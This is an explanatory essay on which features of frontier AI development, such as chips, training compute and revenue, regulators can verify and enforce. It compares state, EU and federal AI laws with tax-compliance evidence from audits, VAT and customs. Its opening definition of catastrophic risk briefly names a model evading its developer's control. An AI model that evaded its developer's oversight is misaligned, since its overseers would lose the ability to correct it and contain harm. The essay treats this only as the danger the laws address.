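# Which features of AI development can be verified well enough to enforce rules

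## What an AI safety rule can attach to

AI safety rules are laws that aim to keep the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, from causing serious harm. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident (AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53*, 2025). The incident might be a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or evading its developer's control.

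Inspectors cannot directly observe that kind of risk in a company, so legislators write rules around something inspectors can check, such as the number of chips, the amount of computation or the company's income. This observable feature is the rule's anchor, much as wages, imports or profit can be the base for a tax. Choosing an anchor is hard for AI, partly because of how companies build models.

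### From chips to a published model

The first thing a rule can attach to is chips. A few firms, of which Nvidia is the best known, design the processors that AI work needs, and even fewer factories make them. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 design) that would have the same computing speed. Buyers install the chips in data centres, buildings with enough power and cooling to run many thousands of them together. Some developers own their data centres and others rent capacity from cloud companies.

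The developer uses those chips for a training run, a long calculation that adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model does its tasks well. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used to train a model. Most American frontier laws use the figure 10^26 FLOP. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 low-precision operations a second at its peak, so 10^26 operations would keep one chip busy for more than 3,000 years, or 20,000 chips for about 58 days. Real runs take longer because the chips operate well below peak speed.

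Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text in an enormous collection. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever produced the rewarded attempts. Developers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on narrower material, or distil it by training a smaller model on its outputs. Distillation can pass on much of the larger model's ability using far less computation.

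Training produces a set of numbers called weights. The weights and the code that runs them make up the model. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Running a finished model, called inference, uses much the same hardware as training.

A developer can do several things with the weights, and often does more than one. Its staff can use the model inside the company, which is called internal deployment whether or not the public ever gets access. The company can sell access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own servers. Income from selling access, or products built on the model, is called deployment revenue. The company can also publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weights.

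### Three jobs for an anchor

An anchor, the feature a rule attaches to, can serve three purposes. It can determine who falls under the rule, usually through a threshold, a quantity above which the rule applies. It can be the quantity that those people must report or keep below a limit. It can also provide a time or place for an official to refuse, inspect or stop something. One feature rarely serves all three purposes.

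Revenue is a good way to decide which developers a rule applies to, because accountants already calculate it. SB 53 puts its heavier duties on frontier developers whose annual gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. But revenue is nearly useless for measuring anything related to safety. It doesn't show what a model can do or which tests its developer ran, so the statute has to cover those things separately.

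Training compute is a better measure, because it is a quantity that grows as a run proceeds and a legislature could cap it. But when a developer owns its data centre, the count is in the developer's own logs, and the operations never pass a border or other checkpoint where an official could count them. SB 53, in AGORA's copy, also relies on something only the developer knows, which is its own intention. The law covers a developer who has trained a frontier model, and also one who has begun training and "intends to use" enough computing power to qualify.

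Rules on chips are easier to enforce than rules on compute because chips are physical objects that cross borders. A licensing official can refuse a shipment, and a customs officer can open one. But chip ownership is a poor guide to whom a safety rule should cover, because the same hardware can train a frontier model, run a chatbot or forecast the weather.

Because of these gaps, legislators attach rules to more than one feature of AI development. A public launch is hard to hide, so release is a convenient time to require reporting. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report by the time a developer deploys a new frontier model. But the statute defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, which excludes models used only by the developer's own staff. To cover those models, it also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary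 of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

### Verifying, enforcing and tracking the danger

Arguments about AI regulation tend to conflate three questions: whether an outsider can verify the feature a rule applies to, whether the authority can enforce the rule once it knows about a breach, and whether the feature tracks the danger that worried the legislature. A rule can meet any one of these tests and fail the others.

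Anyone can easily verify that a model's weights are open by downloading them. But once the weights are released, an order to the developer can't affect the copies on other people's machines.

Even when a regulator knows everything about a breach, enforcement can fail because the penalty is small. SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. For a company just over the law's $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. New York originally set its caps at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Bad publicity may deter companies more than these fines do.

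Other features are closely tied to the danger, but nobody can check them. The clearest case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors. Several proposals would pause or ban it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether such a ban would cover using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. Lorica is a self-described sceptic of new regulation, but the objection holds regardless. A ban on recursive self-improvement cannot be enforced until someone writes a definition that an inspector could apply.

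Rules based on features that are easy to check can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that a broad definition of "frontier" burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one lets risky models through. Earlier compute thresholds drew both complaints. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports the one more important for safety, that the thresholds missed smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training. In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

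SB 53 is also unusually explicit about how to choose an anchor. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" to keep up with the technology. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether parties other than the developer can verify the answer. These aims conflict, since a test based on what a model can do would track the danger more closely but be harder to apply before training. The state has yet to settle the matter, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a guide to implementing the law, still lists which companies to cover among its open design questions.

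### The anchors in force and proposed

The two American thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, remained after several rounds of drafting. California's first attempt, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the developer would have assessed that cost using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. New York's original law, according to an analysis on JD Supra, defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, and it also covered distilled models whose compute cost exceeded $5 million. New York later replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, and the final text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education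 (RAISE) Act* has no separate clause for distillation.

Illinois followed with the same two thresholds in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. All three states count the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. John Bailey compares the three laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and defends starting with mandatory disclosure, arguing that detailed prescriptions would go out of date too quickly.

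The California, New York and Illinois laws are similar but differ in when the state can step in. In California, the Attorney General can sue after the fact over a missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a broken commitment. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement is mostly names, addresses, owners and contacts, but a developer that operates without one is breaking the law. Illinois will also publish a list of the developers who have filed, so outsiders can see who is missing. Illinois also requires more checking than the other two. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party.

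Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft in June 2026 that would have made the three states' regime federal, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. Their FRONTIER Act followed in July. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, describes a 10^26 threshold that the regulator could adjust by rule, with duties that increase with the developer's size. Trahan has since revised the bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) counts it as one of three major federal proposals. The other two are the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and none of the three is law.

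The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, though the developer may contest this. American export controls apply to chips rather than models.

| Rule and status, December 2026 | Who or what it covers | What the covered party must report or limit | Where the authority can intervene |
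|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | General-purpose models; presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold; model evaluations; serious incidents | The EU market, where the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| California SB 53, in force | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Published safety framework; report at release; summaries on internal use; incidents within 15 days | Lawsuit by the Attorney General, up to $1 million per violation |
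| New York RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027 | Same two thresholds | Much the same; incidents within 72 hours | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years; lawsuits, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in stages from 2027 | Same two thresholds | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028; incidents within 72 hours | Disclosure statement, renewed yearly, from 2027; lawsuits, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
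| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Models above 10^26 operations, adjustable; tiers by developer size | Published safety framework; incidents; licensed outside verifiers for the largest developers | Commerce Department rules, and its licences for verifiers |
| MONITOR Act, proposed | Advanced models | Material for the government's approval decision | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Frontier AI companies | Limits on the growth of capabilities, if the government requires them | Government evaluators inside the companies |
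| US chip export controls, in force | Chips above a set computing performance, by destination and user | Sales that need a licence | The export licence |

The second column is mostly training compute, and the third is mostly documents that developers write about themselves. Outsiders are involved only through the Illinois audit, the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, and the evaluators that the SAFE AI Act would send into companies. Everywhere else, authorities start with a company's own account of whether it crossed a threshold or follows its safety framework. Companies have reason to slant that account, since an honest one may bring cost, delay or embarrassment.

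Tax authorities have long relied on reports from taxpayers, who know the most about their own income and gain by understating it. The tax record is valuable because some of those reports have been checked. The US Internal Revenue Service audits random samples of returns and estimates a misreporting rate for each kind of income, which is the net amount misreported as a share of what should have been reported. The analogy is imperfect, because a treasury can tolerate losing some revenue, while a single dangerous model that escapes a safety rule might matter more than all the models the rule covers. But AI rules have no error rates of their own yet; SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. The tax figures cover many kinds of income under one system of law, and they differ enormously between wages, which employers report, and the earnings of the self-employed, which often nobody else reports.

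## Why wages are reported accurately and business income is not

Americans leave about 1 per cent of their wages off their tax returns, but about 55 per cent of the income that nobody else reports to the government. These are averages for the tax years 2014 to 2016, from the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Years 2020 and 2021* (2023). The IRS groups income by how much an outsider, such as an employer or a bank, reports about it, and separates out income on which the payer withholds tax, meaning the payer deducts the tax and sends it to the government. The dollar amounts below come from *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

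| What the IRS receives from outsiders | Main kinds of income | Misreporting rate | Tax lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reports, plus withheld tax | Wages and salaries | 1% | $7 billion |
| Full reports | Pensions, interest, dividends, unemployment and Social Security benefits | 6% | $15 billion |
| Some reports | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% | $43 billion |
| Few reports or none | Sole proprietors, farms, rents, royalties | 55% | $126 billion |

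The misreporting rate is a share of dollars rather than people, and one person's overstatement offsets another's understatement. Suppose three plumbers each earned $100,000, and one reported $40,000, one reported the right figure and one reported $110,000 by mistake. The net misreported amount is $60,000 minus $10,000, or $50,000, which is about 17 per cent of the $300,000 they earned. Business income can also be negative, so the IRS ignores minus signs in the denominator so that one person's losses don't cancel another's profits.

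The 55 per cent figure is not the share of people who cheat. GAO looked at audit results for the roughly 21.5 million people a year who reported income as sole proprietors, meaning owners of unincorporated one-person businesses. About 65 per cent had understated that income, by some $13,500 on average, while 28 per cent had it right and the rest had overstated it. Many of the errors may be honest, and the IRS cannot reliably tell those from evasion. Legal avoidance doesn't count, because someone who rearranges their affairs to owe less has still reported everything correctly.

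### How random audits produce the rates

The IRS usually picks returns to audit because they look risky, so its ordinary audits exaggerate how much the whole population misreports. The misreporting rates come from random samples, which avoid this bias by including returns that nobody suspects. An AI regulator that inspected only the developers it already distrusted couldn't calculate a comparable rate, though there are so few frontier developers that it could inspect them all.

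Examiners miss some underreported income, and the IRS corrects for this with detection-controlled estimation. It compares examiners who have each audited at least 15 returns with the same kind of income, estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found, and raises the results to that level. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tax Gap* (2023) gives a simple example in which some auditors find 5 per cent underreporting for a kind of income, others find 10 per cent, and the IRS assumes 10.

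According to GAO, the statistical adjustment for income that examiners miss raises the estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting from $145 billion a year to $278 billion, and the estimate for sole proprietors from $34 billion to $80 billion. More than half of the estimated loss from sole proprietors is therefore tax on income that no examiner found. If removing the adjustment cut hidden income by the same proportion across the whole bottom row of the table, the 55 per cent rate would fall to roughly 34 per cent. This crude calculation suggests that the gap between wages and business income would remain without the adjustment. IRS officials told GAO they don't know whether the adjustment is too big or too small. It would be too small if some evasion escapes every examiner, and too big if the examiners who find the most are sometimes wrong.

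The random audits cover individuals, and the estimates for other taxpayers are much weaker. For large corporations, the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) relies on a compliance rate from audits for the tax years 2005 to 2011. The agency has no reliable estimate for corporations that never file, and it lacks good data on foreign income, digital assets, and partnerships and similar businesses whose profits are taxed as their owners' income. Frontier AI developers are large companies with specialist lawyers and accountants, so they fall in the part of the tax system with the weakest evidence. The American figures are useful for comparing reporting arrangements, but the 55 per cent figure does not predict how an AI company would behave.

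There are no newer rates. In October 2024 the IRS (2024) projected that Americans had failed to pay $696 billion on time for tax year 2022, about 15 per cent of what they owed, but it largely assumed that people still behaved as they had in 2014 to 2016. The next update was due in autumn 2025. Barry Johnson, who was the agency's chief data and analytics officer when it made the 2022 projection, describes the update as still delayed in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. In September 2026 GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) still treated 2022 as the latest year with an estimate of total tax owed. GAO also estimated that fraud costs the government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year, but gave only a single range for all federal taxes.

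### When hiding income pays

The American figures don't show why people report wages more accurately than business income. The self-employed may be less honest, or their paperwork may be harder, since a wage earner copies one number from a form while a shopkeeper has to work out a profit.

Since Allingham and Sandmo's work in 1972, economists have treated evasion as a gamble. Someone who hides a dollar of income saves tax at rate t if nobody notices. If the authority finds out, they pay the tax after all, plus a penalty of f times the tax. If p is the chance of detection, the expected gain is

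(1 − p)t − p·f·t = t[1 − p(1 + f)].

Hiding a dollar of income pays if the chance of detection, p, is below 1/(1 + f), where f is the penalty as a share of the unpaid tax. With a 75 per cent penalty, the American rate for civil fraud, that threshold is 57 per cent. With a 20 per cent penalty, it is 83 per cent. These figures assume that the taxpayer cares only about the average outcome. A lower chance of detection would deter someone who dislikes risk.

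Under this model, almost everyone should cheat. The Danish tax agency audits about 4.2 per cent of individual returns and rarely imposes fines. If 4.2 per cent were the real chance of detection, the penalty would have to be about 23 times the evaded tax to make hiding income unprofitable. Yet Danes pay nearly all the income tax they owe. Many economists concluded that something outside the model, such as guilt, patriotism or social norms, must keep people honest.

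*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) gives a simpler explanation, that the audit rate is the wrong value for p, the chance of detection. Employers report each worker's pay to the tax agency, and a computer compares it with the worker's return. This catches differences without an audit, so the chance of detecting hidden wages is close to 100 per cent. Cheating then gains almost nothing even if there is no penalty, because the worker ends up paying the tax anyway. Withholding removes any remaining temptation, because a worker who left out some wages would have to ask for a refund of tax the employer had already sent in, on income the employer had already reported.

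Most people have some income of each kind, and someone who decides to cheat will start with whatever is hardest to see. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues' 2009 draft captures this with a fuller condition. A taxpayer stops hiding income at the point where

p(1 + f)(1 + ε) = 1.

Here ε is the percentage rise in the chance of detection when hidden income rises by 1 per cent. The extra term is needed because hiding one more dollar also makes the dollars already hidden more likely to be found. With a 75 per cent penalty and a 5 per cent chance of detection, hiding more income is worthwhile under the simple condition, but under the fuller one it stops being worthwhile once ε reaches about 10. For someone who has hidden all their cash earnings and is now considering hiding their salary, ε is very large because the first missing pay cheque will alert the tax agency, so that person can hide all their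 cash earnings and still report their salary in full.

Detection deters tax evasion more effectively than it deters violations of AI rules. A tax agency that catches an evader collects the tax, so an evader who is certain to be caught gains nothing. A developer that skips a safety test to release a model sooner keeps some of its advantage after the state finds out. If the early release were worth $10 million and the developer kept half of that after being caught, it would still be $4 million ahead after paying the $1 million maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53.

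### The Danish experiment

The Danish agency tested these ideas on about 42,800 employed and self-employed taxpayers. It chose half of them at random, and examiners checked every line of their 2007 filings without warning them first. It did not audit the other half, even when something in a return would normally have triggered an audit. The project used 21 per cent of the agency's audit resources that year.

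In 2008 the agency wrote to some of the employees in both halves before the filing deadline. It told a random third that it would certainly audit their next return and another third that it would audit half of their group. The remaining third got no letter.

In a 2010 working paper, Kleven and colleagues found evasion of 0.3 per cent on income that third parties had reported and 37 per cent on income that only the taxpayer had reported. The abstract of the published 2011 version describes the two rates only as "close to zero" and "substantial". Third parties report 95 per cent of Danish income, so overall evasion was only about 1.8 per cent of reported income in the 2009 draft. These figures count only the evasion that examiners found, so the 37 per cent is a minimum and is better compared with the crude American figure of 34 per cent above than with the official 55 per cent.

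Unlike the American data, the Danish records separated the two kinds of income precisely for each person. Whether a person had self-reported income or losses, and how much, predicted evasion far better than age, sex, marital status or place of residence, which were only weak predictors.

The letters and earlier audits both led people to report more of the income that only they could report, but had no effect on income that third parties reported. The letters went only to employees, so greater dishonesty among the self-employed can't explain that result. When an audit became more likely, employees reported more of the income that nobody else could check, but they had almost nothing to correct in their wages.

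According to the 2009 draft, an audit raised the net income people reported the following year by about 1.1 per cent. The extra tax came to more than half of what the original audits recovered directly. This is a strong argument for inspecting AI developers on matters that only they can report, such as what their internal tests found. Inspections would do much less where a regulator already had a reliable outside record.

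### Why employers rarely help their staff cheat

Matching works only if the outside report is honest. An employer and a worker could agree to report half of a salary and share the tax they save, and the two documents would still match. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) explains why large firms seldom do this. A large firm can't run without accurate payroll and sales records, and many employees see them. Any of those employees might expose the scheme after a quarrel with the boss, object to it on joining the firm, or accidentally show the true accounts to an inspector. Governments can also pay rewards to informers, and a firm has no reliable way to stop its staff from collecting them.

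Wages are reported more accurately than business income because more people would know about a fraud. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the fraud each year, independently of the others. With N employees, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.99^N, which is about 5 per cent in a firm of five, 63 per cent in a firm of 100 and over 99 per cent in a firm of 500. With a 75 per cent penalty, cheating stops being profitable when the chance of detection reaches 57 per cent, which under these assumptions takes about 85 employees.

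Collusion can therefore last in a family business or a small building crew that pays in cash. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez cite research on Mexican payroll taxes by Kumler, Verhoogen and Frias, who found that third-party enforcement worked better in larger firms.

They also cite historical evidence for their theory. In the 14 rich countries they studied, taxes typically took less than 10 per cent of national income until about a century ago and now take 35 to 50 per cent. Almost all of the increase came from income, payroll and value-added taxes, which rely on records that firms keep. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because voters also came to want larger governments over the same century.

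The theory applies fairly well to AI companies, since the leading developers have large staffs and keep detailed logs because engineers need them. But employees can expose a false figure only if they recognise it as false. Every worker knows their own salary, whereas perhaps a few dozen engineers in a company could say how many operations a training run used. A company could also restrict access to the logs for ordinary security reasons, which would reduce the number of possible informers.

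### Reports from the other side of a sale

Customers can act as outside reporters, as employers do, and value-added tax gives business customers this role without asking them to inform on anyone. Each firm charges the tax on its sales and reclaims the tax it paid on its purchases. Suppose a mill sells flour to a baker for $100 plus $19 of tax, and the baker sells bread for $250 plus $47.50 of tax. The baker subtracts the $19 and sends the government $28.50. To claim the $19, the baker needs an invoice from the mill. If the mill leaves the sale out of its accounts, the baker's claim reveals the omission.

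The buyer and seller therefore have opposite interests in reporting the sale. The mill would like to hide it, but the baker would lose $19 if it did. The paper trail ends with the person who buys the bread, who has nothing to reclaim and no reason to keep a receipt.

Dina Pomeranz's 2015 study of Chile tested whether this trail deters evasion. The tax authority sent audit threats to randomly chosen firms. According to Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, the threats had much less effect on sales that both buyer and seller report than on sales without a second report. Audit threats also changed little for Danish wages, where the authority could already compare two records. Computing power is sold along a similar chain, from chip designer to server maker to data centre or cloud company, and an authority could compare the buyer's and seller's records of each sale. The developer at the end of the chain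 uses the computing power itself, so no buyer can report what it was used for.

### Where outside reports fall short

A third party's report covers only the transactions it took part in. A bank or customer can confirm a business's revenue without knowing its costs, and profit depends on both. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal found that when Ecuador's tax authority confronted firms with revenue they had left off their returns, the firms raised both their reported revenue and their reported costs.

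Suppose a firm declares sales of $100,000 and costs of $90,000, for a taxable profit of $10,000. The tax authority has evidence that sales were $130,000. The firm corrects its sales figure but also claims another $28,000 of costs. Its sales are now reported accurately, but its taxable profit has risen by only $2,000. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez make the general point that third-party information has limits when taxpayers can make offsetting changes to figures that are harder to verify.

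An AI developer could use the same trick. Even if a cloud company reported exactly how many chip-hours a customer rented, the customer could describe part of a training run as inference, or as several small experiments. The regulator would have verified the total but learned little about whether any one model had crossed the 10^26 threshold. An outside report is most useful when it covers the whole quantity the rule depends on, as an employer's report of wages does.

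Random audits can also miss the most sophisticated evasion. A 2021 study by Guyton and colleagues, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, looked at taxpayers who disclosed foreign bank accounts soon after a random audit because of an unrelated change in policy. In 93 per cent of those cases the audit had failed to identify the offshore wealth. There were too many disclosures for newly opened accounts to explain the result.

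The researchers also looked at the 0.01 per cent of taxpayers with the highest reported incomes in 2010. Ordinary targeted audits of only some of them found more unpaid tax than the IRS's method estimated for the whole group, even after its adjustment for what examiners miss. That adjustment raises every examiner's results to the level of the best examiner's, so it leaves out offshore accounts that even the best examiner can't find.

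This is a problem for regulating AI mainly by auditing companies. Random tax audits measured evasion well mainly among small operators who cheated in simple ways. A developer could conceal a training run through subsidiaries, foreign data centres and contractors, much as rich taxpayers use partnerships and offshore accounts. If auditors found nothing, the regulator couldn't tell whether the company was honest.

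Legislatures can also undo reporting rules. In 2021 Congress ordered online payment platforms to report any seller who received more than $600 a year, which would have exposed much of the small-business income in the bottom row of the table. The IRS postponed the change several times, and in July 2025, before the $600 limit had ever applied, Congress restored the old one. Platforms now have to report only sellers who receive more than $20,000 and have more than 200 transactions a year. They still have records of smaller sellers' payments, but federal law doesn't require them to send those records to the IRS.

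## Where taxes are collected and how people avoid them

Employers and banks can only report other people's income if they keep good records and the tax office can use them. Governments without that capacity have usually taxed trade instead. *Tariffs and State Capacity* (Madsen, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that tariffs supplied around 90 per cent of US federal revenue until the Civil War. Tariffs were also cheaper to collect, costing the early republic an estimated 4 per cent of gross revenue, against 20 per cent for direct taxes.

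Most goods enter a country through a handful of ports and border posts, so a small staff can watch them. An officer can open a crate and weigh what is inside. Most importantly, customs can hold the cargo until the importer pays the duty, whereas a tax office has to chase people who haven't paid income tax.

Poorer countries still rely on the border to collect taxes, both through tariffs and through value-added tax (VAT) charged on imports as they arrive. *VAT, Tariffs, and Withholding* (Keen 2007) gives the share of gross VAT collected on imports in 33 countries, mostly for 2004 or 2005. The share ranged from 33 per cent in Argentina to 83 per cent in Guinea, and was more than half in 22 of the countries. Registered firms can reclaim the VAT they pay at the port, so some of this money later went back to them, but Keen had no figures on how much.

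A trader who hides from the tax office can't reclaim the VAT paid on imports, so for that trader VAT works like a tariff. Some countries also collect a prepayment of income tax at the port. Pakistan charged 6 per cent of the value of imports, which importers could set against their final tax bill. Burkina Faso charged 1 per cent, or 5 per cent if the importer had no taxpayer number. These prepayments cost honest firms little and collect something from firms that would otherwise pay nothing.

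*VAT Compliance, Trade, and Institutions* (Morrow, Smart and Swistak, 2020) estimates how much VAT goes uncollected on domestic sales by comparing VAT revenue with the share of imports in consumption. If every domestic seller paid, revenue would be the same whether people bought imported or domestic goods. If many evade, revenue should rise with the import share. In Peru, revenue and the import share rose together, with a correlation of 0.93, and the estimated loss on domestic sales was about 63 per cent of the VAT due. In Canada the estimate was 9 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Across the 74 countries in the study, the loss on all consumption was on average about two-thirds smaller than the loss on domestic goods alone, because so much VAT is collected at the border.

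That comparison assumes that importers pay VAT on every import in the official statistics. Those statistics leave out smuggled goods, and an importer who declares half the true value of a shipment pays full VAT on the half that was declared, which is all the statistics record. The study is good evidence that borders collect more reliably than inland tax offices in many countries, but it can't measure smuggling or undeclared value.

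### What importers hide

When goods are shipped from one country to another, each country's customs service makes its own record. The exporter usually has little reason to lie, while the importer may save a lot of money by lying. *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Fisman and Wei, 2003) compared Hong Kong's records of its 1998 exports to China with China's records of the same trade, for 1,663 products.

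The two sets of figures would have differed even if nobody had cheated, because Chinese officials counted some goods that merely passed through Hong Kong as Hong Kong's own. On average this made China's figures the larger ones, so the size of the gap couldn't serve as an estimate of evasion. But both kinds of goods were taxed at the same rate, so these errors shouldn't have been worse for heavily taxed products. A gap that grew with the tax rate would therefore point to evasion.

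The gap was about 3 per cent larger for each extra percentage point of tax (tariff plus VAT). Raising the average rate from 36 to 37 per cent would have increased the tax on each declared dollar by 2.8 per cent and cut declared imports by about 3 per cent, so China would have collected slightly less money. Evasion responded little to the tax at low rates and much more above about 34 per cent.

Many importers cheated by describing a heavily taxed product as a similar one with a lower rate. Once Fisman and Wei allowed for this mislabelling, they found no evidence that importers understated total quantities. In 1996, for example, the highest and lowest tax rates within narrow categories of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap between reported exports and reported imports was 64 per cent larger for the types with the highest rates. After China made its furniture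 rates uniform in 1997, that 64 per cent difference shrank to about 3 per cent.

Importers in Eastern Europe evaded tariffs mostly by lying about prices. *Differentiated Products and Evasion of Import Tariffs*, by Javorcik and Narciso, compared the exports Germany reported to ten countries between 1992 and 2003 with the imports those countries recorded. An extra percentage point of tariff was associated with a 0.4 per cent larger gap for goods with a standard market price and a 1.7 per cent larger gap for goods without one. A customs officer who sees copper invoiced at half the exchange price knows that something is wrong, but has no standard price to check for a machine made to order. A corrupt officer can therefore plausibly claim not to have noticed that the machine was underpriced.

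The honesty of customs officers made a large difference. The gap rose with the tariff in eight of the ten countries, most steeply in Russia and Ukraine, where surveys of firms suggested a lot of bribery at customs. There was no significant relationship in Slovenia, which had the least customs corruption in the survey, or in trade between Germany and the United States. Importers can also change methods. Javorcik and Narciso found that after countries joined the World Trade Organization, importers began to understate quantities where tariffs were high, and there were signs of more mislabelling.

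A government can avoid arguments about value by charging a fixed sum on each gallon or yard, known as a specific duty. In 1846 the US Congress did the opposite, replacing every specific duty with a percentage of the goods' value. Madsen and colleagues compared 13 goods that switched, all alcoholic drinks except cigars, with five that hadn't had a purely specific duty. Reported prices of the goods that switched fell by roughly 40 per cent relative to the others, even after adjusting for buyers moving to cheaper varieties. Eighteen goods are too few to trust the exact figure, but customs officials at the time also complained of a rise in fraudulently low valuations.

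Specific duties can be unfair because units of the same good may differ in value. Six cents a yard is a heavy tax on cheap cloth but a trivial one on fine cloth. Congress could reduce the unfairness by writing narrower categories, but then officials had to tell the categories apart. British mills could roll iron bars to look like hammered iron and so escape a higher duty, and detecting this took an officer who knew some chemistry. Madsen and colleagues found that American legislators tended to use specific duties for uniform goods such as commodities, where the number of units most closely reflects value.

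### The American tariffs of 2025 and 2026

The recent American tariffs on Chinese goods have given importers a strong reason to evade them, and much of the suspected evasion is transshipment, which means sending goods through a third country to disguise where they came from. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) gives a central estimate, from the supply-chain company Exiger, of $75 billion of illegally transshipped goods between February 2025 and February 2026. Other estimates in the report run from $34 billion to $303 billion, but they use different data and different definitions of illegal transshipment, so the range is a poor guide to the likely error in any one of them. The White House also has a stake in these estimates, since it is campaigning for tougher enforcement of its own tariffs.

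News reports of the lost revenue disagree because they assume different tariff differences. CP24 (2026) put the loss at $19 billion to $26 billion, and Fortune (2026) at $19 billion to $34 billion. The White House multiplied the value of the goods by the tariff the importers might have avoided. On $75 billion of goods, a difference of 25 percentage points comes to about $19 billion, 35 points to $26 billion and 45 points to $34 billion.

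Another estimate uses Fisman and Wei's method of comparing two countries' trade records. Bloomberg Government's *China’s $112 Billion Cargo Gap Shows Peak US Tariff Evasion* (2026) describes a record difference between Chinese and American figures for the same trade. Some of that gap could be legal, because the American "first sale" rule lets importers value goods at the price the factory charged. If a factory sells a lamp to a trading company for $10 and the trading company sells it to an American importer for $16, the importer may pay duty on $10 while China's export record shows $16. Critics told Bloomberg that the rule makes under-reporting easier, and a bill in Congress would abolish it.

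Customs also loses its main advantage once it releases the goods. A company based in China can be the legal importer and own very little in the United States, so if Customs discovers a false declaration a year later, it may find nothing to seize. A bipartisan bill would require foreign importers to hold enough American assets to cover the tariffs they might owe, but it hasn't advanced. Smugglers have moved AI chips through third countries in much the same way, and the authorities have far more power before a shipment leaves than after.

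### Where along the chain to collect

The collection point is the stage in a supply chain at which the government measures and enforces a duty. A port is one example. Within a country, the government has to choose whether to collect from producers, distributors, shops or customers, and the American experience with diesel shows that this choice matters a great deal.

American governments tax diesel burned on the road but not diesel burned for heating or in farm machinery. The two fuels used to be identical, so a trucking firm could fill its trucks with untaxed diesel and an inspector who checked a tank couldn't tell. In October 1993 the federal government began requiring red dye in untaxed diesel, added at the point of distribution. After that, an inspector who found red fuel in a truck on the highway had proof that it was untaxed.

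Marion and Muehlegger (2008), in *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation*, found that sales of taxed diesel rose 26 per cent after the dye was introduced, while sales of heating oil fell by a similar amount. Much of the fuel sold as heating oil had apparently been going into trucks. Evaders also adapted. In the working paper, Marion and Muehlegger found that sales of kerosene and jet fuel, which had no dye, rose afterwards. They also estimated that, before the dye, a 10 per cent increase in the tax rate raised revenue by about 6 per cent, and would have raised it by 8.5 per cent without evasion.

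States levy their own diesel taxes, and some collect from retailers while others collect from firms further up the supply chain. Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues (2016), in *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold*, found a large effect when states moved collection up from the retailer. More of the tax showed up in the pump price, and revenue increased. In the simplest economic models, the point of collection doesn't affect the pump price, because whoever pays the tax passes the cost along.

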